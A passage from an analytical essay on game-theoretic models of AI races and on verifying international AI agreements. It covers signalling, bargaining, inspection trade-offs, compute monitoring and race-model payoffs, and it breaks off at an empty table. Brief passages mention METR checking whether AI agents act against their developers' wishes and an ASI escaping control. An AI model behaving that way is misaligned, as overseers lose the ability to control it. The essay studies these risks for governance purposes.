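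- A trustworthy player that restrains itself expects to lose 0.7α in the small round and to gain 0.2 in the large one. If it refuses, it expects only 0.1α. Restraint pays if α is at most 0.25.

The first step should therefore carry between 20 and 25 per cent of the stakes of the main agreement. Exploiters would imitate a smaller step, and honest players would not risk a larger one. If the initial trust is one in three, the range runs from 67 to 200 per cent. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step exists however little the sides trust each other. The calculation supports this, but the range becomes very narrow when trust is low, and governments can't measure the stakes of an AI agreement to within a few percentage points.

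Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, mostly students, who played for money. Trustworthy pairs reached mutual restraint in the large round most often when the stakes of the small round were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts. Cooperative moves were also better evidence of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. But when initial trust was one in three, pairs of trustworthy players still ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Costly signals therefore help, but much less than they would among perfectly rational players, and they help least when mistrust is greatest.

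An AI developer might send a costly signal by holding back a finished model for outside testing while rivals sell theirs, which a developer planning to exploit others' restraint would be very reluctant to do. A government might send one by opening one of its large data centres to foreign inspectors. A government that intends to race would give up little by joining the planned incident channel between the United States and China, so joining it is weak evidence that either country would accept limits.

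### Agreeing on a standard but not on which one

Inspections and reassurance do not help two parties that trust each other but want different rules. Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that this was the usual difficulty in international communications, which include broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telephone networks and observation by satellite. States disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. They were not stuck with an outcome they all wanted to leave.

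Power decided most of these disputes. No common rules emerged where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and satellite observation, so the stronger states acted as they chose. States did agree on rules for the radio spectrum, where they were more evenly matched and needed each other's cooperation. New technologies then shifted power and reopened the question of whom the rules should favour. Krasner criticised scholars who treated cooperation as a matter of better information and well-designed institutions, because they ignored who gets to choose among the possible agreements.

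Such disputes can easily arise over AI standards. Two governments may both want a rule requiring testing before release, but one wants it to cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute, while the other wants it to cover models that pass certain capability tests. The first rule most burdens the country with the most chips, and the second most burdens the country that gets the most capability from each chip. Each government could accept either rule but still spend years insisting on the one it prefers.

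Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to asking whether states face a cheating problem or a dispute over terms, because they nearly always face both. They first have to choose among many possible agreements and then enforce the one they chose. In Fearon's model, two states can adopt either of two agreements, and each holds out for the one it prefers until one gives in. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cheating is detected only after a delay.

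A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a cheater has more to lose, but it also makes holding out for better terms more attractive, because the winner will enjoy them for longer and a year without an agreement matters less. Suppose each state values its own favourite standard at 1 a year, the rival's at 0 and no standard at −5, while a cheater gains 20 a year until someone notices. If the states discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, the agreement holds as long as cheating is detected within 0.22/*r* years. In the slowest equilibrium of the model, the average wait for an agreement is 1/(10*r*) years.

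| Yearly discount rate | Longest lag at which the agreement holds | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years |

In other equilibria one side gives way sooner, and real negotiators can propose compromises that the model leaves out. Fearon replied that delay may still persist, because each side is unsure how little the other would accept and can hold out to show that it can withstand the delay. World trade talks fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to sign a deal ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

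The two stages also interact, because an agreement that favours one side gives the other less to lose by cheating and so is harder to enforce. If the developers' promise gave one of them 8 a quarter and the other 4, the second would keep it only if δⁿ were at least 6/8. At a discount factor of 0.8, its rival would have to be able to detect cheating within a quarter, instead of the nine months that an equal split allows. A government that negotiates better terms for itself may therefore end up with an agreement that its rival will break.

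When negotiators expect a standard to govern AI for decades, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. An interim standard that expires in a year or two reduces that incentive, but it also leaves a cheater with less future cooperation to lose. Real deadlines also help, and so do trades in which each side gets its way on the clause it cares about most.

Fearon also gave a reason for caution about Oye's advice to suspect Deadlock first. Scholars have often called it Deadlock when talks failed because neither side would concede, since the two look alike from outside. But many of the failures they studied hurt both sides, which suggests that an agreement could have benefited both. Fearon raised the same objection to Evangelista's study of the 1950s disarmament talks, so even that well-documented deadlock is open to dispute. In Grieco's trade cases, Fearon found little evidence that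 the Americans or Europeans feared military threats or economic extortion from a partner that gained more, and thought ordinary hard bargaining explained the record better.

The risk of cheating can also prevent an agreement, even if it never comes up in negotiations. If both sides expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so they either stay out of the talks or sign something vague.

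### When inspection reveals too much

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts, instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to find out could also spy. The parties disagreed about more than the number of inspections, so four more a year might not have settled the dispute. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required on-site inspections.

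Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory on this difficulty. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the side doing it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

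The numbers from the developers' promise can illustrate this for two states. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 6 to each, going without one is worth 2, and cheating is worth 10 if it goes unnoticed and 2 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability *m*, cheating is worth 10 − 8*m* on average, which is no longer better than keeping the agreement once *m* reaches 0.5. But the inspectors also learn where the other state is weak. If their own government could use this to raise the value of breaking away from 2 to 2 + 5*m*, it would keep the agreement only if *m* was no more than 0.8. Both states would then keep the agreement at any *m* between 0.5 and 0.8. If what the inspectors learned were twice as useful, the upper limit would fall to 0.4, below the 0.5 needed to deter cheating. No level of inspection would then work, although both states would still prefer keeping an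 agreement to going without one.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons, and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count with their own spies. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered only arms that each side could watch from outside.

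The theory implies that states would always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed only whether they were complying, however great the temptation to cheat. This overstates how reliably real negotiations would succeed, because the model leaves out domestic opponents and assumes that inspections cost nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics object mainly because monitoring is too weak to satisfy them. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, treats politics as a more independent obstacle, since opponents of a treaty can use any remaining doubt to demand more inspection.

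The situation is a deadlock if no level of monitoring is acceptable to both sides. Both would prefer mutual restraint to none, and both would answer yes to Oye's first question. But restraint has to come with some form of inspection, and every available version of the agreement is worse than no agreement for at least one side. Unlike a deadlock over growth or a lead in the race, this one would end if someone invented an inspection that revealed less. The parties would then have an ordinary cheating problem, which they could solve.

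### What inspectors could check in 2026

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on counting computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the parties set a threshold of computation above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors check all computing power above it.

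*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes specific numbers for such a threshold. Under its draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those above 10²². The ban would already have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training used about four times the limit. Intelligence services and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

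Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose, that the United States would give up its lead, and that verification might leak secrets. Better inspections could fix only the risk of leaks.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what the technology looks like and what is near it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley uses the paper to compare missile silos, which stay in one place and are easy to recognise, with biological weapons, which can be made in the same tanks as beer or vaccines. AI falls between the two. A large data centre is easy to find, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who asked for enough records to check a training limit might also learn how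 quickly the country could expand its computing power and how its best laboratory trains models.

Hardware-based checks are meant to show compliance without revealing these secrets. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could certify facts about the chip's use, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the rest of the record. In the earlier example, inspectors could then reach a higher *m* while learning fewer secrets.

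Rivals would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they design it together and justify every choice to each other, or that each bloc build its own and the chip lock itself whenever the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one tampered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Even one compromised device might be enough for a thief to copy a powerful model out of a protected data centre, so the proposal also calls for international monitors and cameras in the factories, and for packaging that reveals tampering during shipment.

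Nobody has yet built such a system that rival governments could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Most of the feasible ones help a government monitor chips or administer its own rules. Examples include software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays and licences that require companies to report. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are still in research and development. They include on-chip meters of computation, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in the hardware.

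Even with good meters, a permitted training run may eventually produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. They can also improve a finished model without a new training run by giving it more computation when it answers questions. Another problem is that the analysis that helps inspectors also helps spies, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) noted about small satellites and AI in arms control generally. Daley extends this point to AI agreements, arguing that someone who combines routine compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use might reconstruct a laboratory's schedule. A state that fears this will release less data, and its rival will then demand more access.

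Governments could already exchange incident reports, declare their large data centres, and check each other's declarations against satellite images, power consumption and chip sales. They could also announce large training runs in advance, as in Daley's test case, though a rival could confirm only part of what they announced. They can't yet prove to each other that they are keeping to a limit on training without opening sensitive facilities. Two governments that both want such a limit may therefore be in deadlock over it, but the state of verification technology is no longer a good excuse for failing to agree on the milder standards.

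## A model of the AI race in which either diagnosis can hold

A payoff matrix takes as given how the parties rank the possible outcomes. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives how two competing firms rank them from how dangerous AI is, how fast safety work advances and how much a firm earns by being ahead. Depending on those three factors, the same two firms can be in deadlock, face a cheating problem or face a trust problem. The paper examines whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. It appeared in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

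### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time gains 2. The safety level is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm's capability rises faster than the safety level if it races, and at the same speed if it develops at speed g, which is called pacing here.

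There is no danger while both firms are at or below the safety level. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. At a hazard of 0.9, the chance of no disaster in one unit of time is e^(−0.9), or 41 per cent. The hazard may jump as soon as the more capable firm passes the safety level, and may keep growing as that firm moves further above it.

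Only the more capable firm's position affects the danger, so a firm that is behind adds no risk by catching up, and slowing down does not reduce the risk if a rival at the same level keeps racing. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because capabilities above the safety level stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so two firms that advance equally both earn more. Development costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which is higher than α − β so that their total discounted profits stay finite.

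Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and each firm's discounted total is 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its starting profit rate. If both race at a constant hazard h, profits grow at α − β but may end at any moment, and the total is 1/(r − (α − β) + h) times the starting profit rate.

### The effective hazard and its two cutoffs

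When the hazard grows during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth as much as it is under the changing one. It equals 1/R − (r − α + β), where R is the value of racing together. It is also an average of the hazards the firms would meet during the race, weighted by the share of the race's value they would earn at each moment. Impatient firms therefore give little weight to dangers that appear late.

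The effective hazard has two cutoffs. The lower one is (1 − g)(α − β). Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace, so the lower cutoff is the growth that both give up by pacing. If the effective hazard is below it, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and no equilibrium has them pacing together forever, because either firm could switch to racing and earn at least as much as in a joint race, at the same risk, whatever its rival did.

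The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that races regardless. By slowing from 1 to g, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In return, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the effective hazard is above the cutoff, the leader gains by slowing alone.

Between the cutoffs, both pacing and racing are Markov equilibria. In a Markov equilibrium, each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and safety level, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan in any situation, including ones that never arise. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms whose capabilities match the safety level develop at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader waits, provided the leader is better off waiting.

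### One example at three levels of danger

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with the same hazard at every distance above safety. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh use these four values in one of their illustrations, but they chose them for convenience rather than estimating them from industry data.

Suppose each firm must commit at the start to pacing or racing forever. Pacing together is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and racing together is worth 1/(2 + h). Racing against a rival that paces is worth 1/(1.5 + h), and pacing against a rival that races is worth 1/(3 + h).

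| Hazard | Both pace (CC) | Both race (DD) | Only the other paces (DC) | Only this firm paces (CD) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 | Stag Hunt |

The game changes at the two cutoffs. At the lower one, pacing together becomes better than racing together. At the upper one, pacing together also becomes better than racing while the rival paces, so neither side is tempted to cheat.

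At a hazard of 0.3, the firms prefer to race even though racing is certain to end in disaster eventually. The disaster is on average 3.3 units of time away, and the firms value a unit of profit at that point at less than a ten-thousandth of a unit today. Permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium here. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that, under heavier discounting, permanent joint racing is the only possible outcome when the firms start level. Their proof requires r plus the effective hazard to exceed 5, but in this example the sum is 3.3.

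At 0.9 the firms would rather both pace. If each can see the other's speed immediately and adjust its own, grim trigger can keep them pacing. A firm that started racing would earn 0.345 instead of 0.417, because its rival would immediately race too. But racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader therefore has no reason to slow down unless it expects the rival to slow down too.

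At 1.2, the same temporary slowdown earns the leader about 0.322, compared with 0.3125 for racing straight away. The leader therefore gains by slowing down alone, so universal racing is no longer a Markov equilibrium. Two level firms may still not pace, because if one races whatever happens, the other cannot reduce the danger by holding back.

### How late a rival may notice

Firms usually develop a model well before they release it. In the last part of the paper, a rival can therefore see a new model only after a fixed lag L, which is also when the model starts to earn profit and create risk. A firm can race in secret for L units of time while its rival continues to pace. When the rival finds out, it races too, but the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for as long as the race lasts.

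In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the cheater's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5 until its rival responds. After subtracting this growth from the discount rate and adding the hazard, the effective discount rate is 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. Once both firms race, profits grow at only 1, and the rate becomes 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

The first term covers the time before the rival responds, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing holds as long as this total is no more than 0.400. The total reaches 0.400 when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, or L ≈ 0.61. With a longer lag, pacing collapses even though both firms prefer it to racing, which makes this a cheating problem.

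The same calculation gives the longest lag at other hazards.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

In this model, a greater chance of disaster makes promises easier to keep, whereas in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a greater chance that someone would win the race made them harder to keep. The difference arises because a cheater here creates the danger and also suffers from it.

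The length of a unit of time in the model depends on how fast the firms discount profits. If they discount by 30 per cent a year, a unit is ten years, the hazard of 0.9 is about 9 per cent a year, and the longest lag is about six years. If they discount by 100 per cent a year, a unit is three years and the longest lag is less than two years.

When the lag is shorter than 0.61, pacing is an equilibrium and the remaining difficulty is trust. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every positive lag and every level of danger, because if a rival always races, a firm level with it loses profit by slowing down and makes no one safer.

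The lag also affects how much trust the firms need. Suppose each firm either paces until it sees a breach or races from the start. With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.3, a firm earns 0.400 if both pace, 0.382 if it races while its rival paces, 0.345 if both race and 0.284 if it paces while its rival races. This is a Stag Hunt, in which pacing is the better plan only if the firm is at least 77 per cent sure that its rival will pace. The threshold is 42 per cent at a lag of 0.1 and 94 per cent at a lag of 0.5. As detection gets faster, pacing therefore first becomes possible and then requires less confidence in the rival.

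Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example to an embedded evaluator such as METR, a group that tests AI systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic company-wide assessments were a much more promising way to judge misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release. A test at release comes at the end of the lag, when a cheater already has its lead. But METR was looking for signs that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and an evaluator policing an agreement would also have to tell rivals quickly how far each firm had got.

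METR's pilot also casts doubt on the race model's simplifying assumption that a new AI system is harmless until its release. If the agents that companies use internally are already dangerous, the risk begins before the rival can see anything.

### The same race under three diagnoses

Three pairs of firms, with the parameters of the example, could all be racing for different reasons.

| Hazard | Lag | Both pace | Both race | One firm cheats | Diagnosis |
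|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.485 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.410 | Cheating problem |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.382 | Trust problem |

In each pair, both firms develop at speed 1 from the start. Capabilities and profits are the same across the pairs at every moment until a disaster, so an observer with perfect records of both could not tell the pairs apart. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence, because half a unit of racing passes safely 86 per cent of the time at a hazard of 0.3 and 64 per cent at 0.9.

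Cutting the lag from 1 to 0.3 would turn the cheating problem into a trust problem, which the firms could solve by reassuring each other. It would not help the pair in deadlock, because at a hazard of 0.3 each firm would race even if its rival could immediately see everything it did.

### How a shared interest appears and disappears

A coordination failure can turn into a deadlock while the firms are still working out how to trust each other, because their mutual interest in pacing can vanish if they wait too long. Suppose two evenly matched firms face a hazard of 0.9 and have already raced past the safety level. To be safe again, they must pause until safety catches up. During the pause, they earn no growth and still face the hazard. If they are more than 0.062 above the safety level, both do better by continuing to race than by pausing. They pass that point after racing for only 0.12 units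 of time.

A large lead can have the same effect. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to let its rival catch up. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader at the safety level accepts this only if it is less than 0.29 ahead, which means earning up to about 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a bigger lead, it races. Yet if both firms paced and kept the gap as it was, each would earn 0.400 times its starting profit, compared with 0.345 in a race. If the lead is small, both kinds of agreement beat racing, but the firms disagree on terms because the follower wants to catch up and the leader wants to stay ahead.

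When the hazard grows with the distance above safety, whether firms are in deadlock can depend on their patience. In Fudenberg and Koh's own version of the example, the hazard is about 6.41 times that distance, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms' discount rate r were 8 instead of 3, the effective hazard would be about 0.41. The cutoffs do not depend on r, so these more impatient firms would be in deadlock over the same technology.

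Faster safety progress can end a deadlock because firms give up less by pacing. At a hazard of 0.3, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.444, which is more than the 0.435 from racing. But both firms might still race. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

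Safety measures that make racing less dangerous can increase the risk of disaster. If engineers cut the hazard of racing from 0.9 to 0.3, they would remove the firms' shared interest in pacing. Two firms that had been pacing safely might then start to race, with a 26 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Each firm in the model knows that its rival will respond to incentives. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, studies what happens when firms are unsure of this. In its model, stopping is permanent, the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops rather than a rational one. In the main numerical example, with an average detection lag of 2 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if the firms think a rival is less than about 9 per cent likely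 to be rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can keep firms from stopping. Each firm would prefer proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too, and it loses little by waiting if that proof will arrive quickly. If the firms think a rival is about 8 per cent likely to be rational, they can stop together when the average detection lag is above 2.3 units, but not when it is between 0.56 and 2.3. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response. A moderately fast inspection system may therefore be worse than a slow one if mistrust is severe.

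Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also agree on how great the danger is. If one put the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.9, the first would prefer racing and the second pacing, so they would be in deadlock. A single firm may also be unsure whether the hazard is 0.3 or 0.9. If it had to commit to racing or pacing forever, it would choose to race together only if it thought the lower figure more than 61 per cent likely.

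In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society. In the example with a hazard of 0.3, suppose each firm counts an additional loss of c, in units of its starting profit rate, when a disaster happens. After discounting, this lowers the value of racing by 0.3c/3.3, so the deadlock disappears once c exceeds about 0.38, slightly less than the whole value of pacing. Legal liability could have a similar effect, but only if someone could still collect from the firm after the disaster.

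The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed is harder to defend, since developers' choices affect that speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that technological development can speed up solutions to the risks it creates. Suppose safety would advance at 0.5 if the firms raced but at only 0.25 if they slowed to match its pace. Pacing would then be worth 1/2.75, or 0.364, while racing together at a hazard of 0.7 would be worth 0.370. The firms would be in deadlock, but an analyst who treated safety's speed as fixed at 0.5 would value pacing at 0.400 and find a shared interest. If firms that paced moved staff from capabilities to safety research, the same analyst would undervalue pacing and could mistake a shared interest for deadlock.

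Fudenberg and Koh also prove their cutoffs only for two firms. In *Racing to Ruin* they extend one result to larger groups, a limit on how far firms develop the technology when each sees immediately that another has stopped. Other work suggests that the number of firms matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. With more firms, it is also more likely that at least one is impatient, sceptical about the danger or too far ahead to want an agreement.

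Fudenberg and Koh write in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they prove nothing about governments, which pursue security as well as revenue and may weigh a disaster differently from a firm. If the results did carry over, a government that cared almost entirely about its position relative to its rival would have a β close to α, and the lower cutoff would be close to zero. Two such governments that were level in the race would prefer pacing at almost any level of hazard, because racing together would leave their relative position unchanged. This differs from Grieco's account, in which a concern for relative gains produces deadlock, because Grieco's states gain unequally from an agreement and these two would gain equally. The upper cutoff does not depend on β, so each government would still be tempted to race in secret.

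## What other models of the AI race assume

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that hold back give up growth, so both can be better off racing. In most other published models, restraint lowers the risk of disaster without delaying the benefits of AI, so these models can produce a cheating problem or a trust problem but rarely a deadlock.

### The original race model

Researchers have been building on the same basic model since *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures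 the enmity between teams.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, their risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions sharply.

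In the first example, each team expects a payoff of 0.25, but would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions. Someone would still build the AI, and each team would be equally likely to finish first. The teams therefore have a cheating problem. For two teams to be in deadlock, *e* would have to be above 2, meaning that each would prefer certain disaster to an even chance of the rival winning. Armstrong and colleagues consider only values up to 1, at which a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

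### One race, two readings

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from a catastrophe. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25.

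| Shared cost *c* | Neither accelerates (CC) | Both accelerate (DD) | Only this country does (DC) | Only the other does (CD) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Stag Hunt |

The game changes when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the amount a country gains, before counting the danger, by accelerating while its rival does not. Here that amount is 2. Mutual restraint is always better than mutual acceleration by exactly *c*, so deadlock would require a negative *c*, which Abraham and colleagues dismiss as implausible. A country cannot avoid the danger by holding back alone, so if its rival accelerates, it always does better to accelerate too.

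Their second version lasts for many rounds, and the countries earn interim returns from lesser AI systems until AGI arrives, which makes deadlock possible. Suppose *c* is 3, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and each country earns 1 in every earlier round if neither accelerates and 2 if both do. There are nine such rounds on average, so each country can expect 6 + 9 = 15 if neither accelerates and 3 + 18 = 21 if both do. Abraham and colleagues concentrate on the opposite case, in which restraint earns more in the interim and cooperation is easier. Even in this version, accelerating affects only who is likely to reach AGI first, not how soon it arrives.

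A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also begins with a mutual interest. In its initial game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead.

The argument that the AI race is a Stag Hunt usually rests on how dangerous the race is. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project, an AI able to defeat armies might escape control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow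 their own government. Both the United States and its rival would therefore prefer that neither built ASI.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The printed matrix fits their argument only if the column player's payoff is read first. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 1/9 chance (about 11 per cent) that the other will too. This supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect".

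Another of their examples implies that a state would need far more confidence that its rival would hold back. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. It considers losing control and China building ASI equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too.

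Katzke and Futerman rule out deadlock by arguing that a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. This follows if both states value survival above everything else. A government that expected ASI to bring enormous growth or cure major diseases might accept a small risk of these outcomes.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a Prisoner's Dilemma and revise its payoffs one argument at a time. The last column shows how sure an actor must be that the other will hold back before it holds back itself.

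| Revision | CC | DD | DC | CD | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Never enough |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Never enough |
| A lead is worth less | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 33% |

They lower the value of a mutual race partly because faster progress gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it, and because laws and institutions adapt slowly. They lower the value of racing alone because a small lead may not bring dominance, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. They raise the value of cooperation because it could reduce the dangers of AI and the risk of war.

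The first revision leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma because it applies the added danger only when both countries race. But a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that danger lowered the payoff from racing alone to 2.5, the first revision would already turn the game into a Stag Hunt.

Mutual restraint is better than a mutual race in all four rows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that racing might bring the benefits of AGI sooner, but they don't include this in the payoffs. If delay reduced the value of mutual restraint by more than 1 in the first row, or more than 4 in the last, the actors would prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint and would be in deadlock.

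### Four worlds in which a pause costs nothing

A more detailed model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who ask when a moratorium on ASI would be in a state's own interest. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Four quantities determine what they prefer:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, starting from 0 at parity.
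- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control of ASI, called K here, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Both states pay it, and it can be far above 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck decides the race.

If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a paused rival competes as if its capability were 0.15 higher. If it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, whereas a state that pauses and wins has none. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

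| Cost of losing control, K | Both pause (CC) | Both race (DD) | Only this state races (DC) | Only the other races (CD) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
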